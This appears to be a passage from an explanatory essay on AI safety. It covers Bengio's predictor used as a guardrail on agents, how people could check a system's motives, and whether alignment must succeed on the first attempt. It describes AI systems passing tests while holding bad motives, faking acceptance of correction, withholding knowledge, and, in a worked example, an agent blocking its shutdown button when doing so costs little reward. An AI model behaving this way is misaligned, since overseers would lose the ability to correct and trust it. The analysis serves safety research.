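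*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two features of training that should keep the predictor from acquiring goals. One is that software labels most text as something somebody said. If a character in a novel says "I must not die", the predictor learns that a character said this, and has to explain the statement without adopting the wish.

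The other is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Suppose developers kept whichever predictor's published forecasts came true most often. A forecast that a bank would fail could frighten customers into withdrawing their money, and the predictor would score well for a collapse it had caused. A predictor trained on a fixed set of data can't raise its score this way.

The predictor could also serve as a guardrail on systems that act. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and the patch goes ahead only if the risk is below a set limit. Bengio and colleagues would compare the odds of harm with and without the action. If a patch raised the chance of a network failure from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold, and a guardrail with a fivefold limit would block the patch.

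A dangerous predictor could get past this guardrail only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor if they are rare to begin with and nothing in training favours them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster required 20 underestimates, each with a 10% chance. The probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰ if they were independent, but might be as high as 10% if one misconception could cause them all.

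To rely on this result, developers would have to show that a real system met its conditions:

- Training ignores the consequences of predictions, even when developers choose which version to keep.
- Dangerous predictors are as rare as the proof requires.
- Software can reliably separate claims from facts. The paper gives requirements for this software but no finished algorithm.
- The data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers, because the proof covers only harms that an ideal reasoner would expect from those data.

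The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it doesn't rule out someone building the predictor into an agent. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also accepts that the predictor might withhold knowledge, so it would only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio acknowledged that companies are building agents because people want them, and suggested using predictors in the short term to improve the agents' guardrails. The capability gap could then reappear between the predictor and the agent, because a predictor much less capable than the agent might not foresee the effects of the agent's actions.

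### Checking the motives

A system that cares about people and one that merely expects to be caught if it misbehaves would both behave well under supervision. Field reports that Hinton made this point in November 2026, when he said that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. People would have to check a system's motives to trust them, and the capability gap makes this hard.

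Suppose a system is equally likely to have good or bad motives, and a system with good motives passes every test. If a system with bad motives passes each test 80% of the time, independently, then a system that passes 20 tests in a row has only about a 1% chance of having bad motives. If a system with bad motives recognises tests well enough to pass each one 99% of the time, the chance after 20 passes is still 45%.

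People might avoid part of this problem by checking less. They could test whether a system accepts correction without judging every plan it makes, though the system might fake its acceptance too. With Bengio's predictor, they could concentrate on checking the training procedure, which they design themselves and can inspect before the system is very capable. They would still need evidence that the procedure worked as the theory assumed.

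### Whether the first attempt has to succeed

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. When a rocket explodes, engineers can usually find the cause and build a better one. AI developers can learn from failures this way only while their systems are too weak to defeat them. They could not fully test a system's motives until it was able to take over, and if those motives turned out to be bad, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

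Critics reply that people can test and correct AI systems' motives while the systems are still weaker than humans, so the first superintelligence would come after many earlier attempts to get those motives right. Hinton's remark that people are still in control depends on this, as does Goertzel's hope of raising AI well. The 2026 breakouts give the reply some support, because the agents misbehaved long before they could have overpowered humanity, and their developers discovered and disclosed the misbehavior.

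Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that such forecasts can't be proved wrong. They have a stake in this, since critics say their work on AI will destroy the world. But the objection has some merit, because if good behaviour by weaker systems never counts against the forecast, nothing could count against it until it was too late. Developers can test part of the forecast by checking whether a model stays willing to accept correction as they make it more capable.

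Good results from weaker systems would still be limited evidence about a superintelligence. If 100 models in a row accepted correction, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3%, but only for models like those 100. The shutdown example shows how a more capable system could behave differently with the same motives. Suppose the agent gets no reward for shutting down. If blocking its button would reduce its reward by 50, it leaves the button alone, because it expects 60 that way and only 50 by blocking. Once it can block the button with a reduction of less than 40, it will.

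People would learn most from systems capable enough to try to resist but not capable enough to succeed. Each failed attempt would give developers a chance to find the cause, but training away only the behaviour they noticed might produce systems that hide it better. A large jump in capability from one model to the next could skip this stage.
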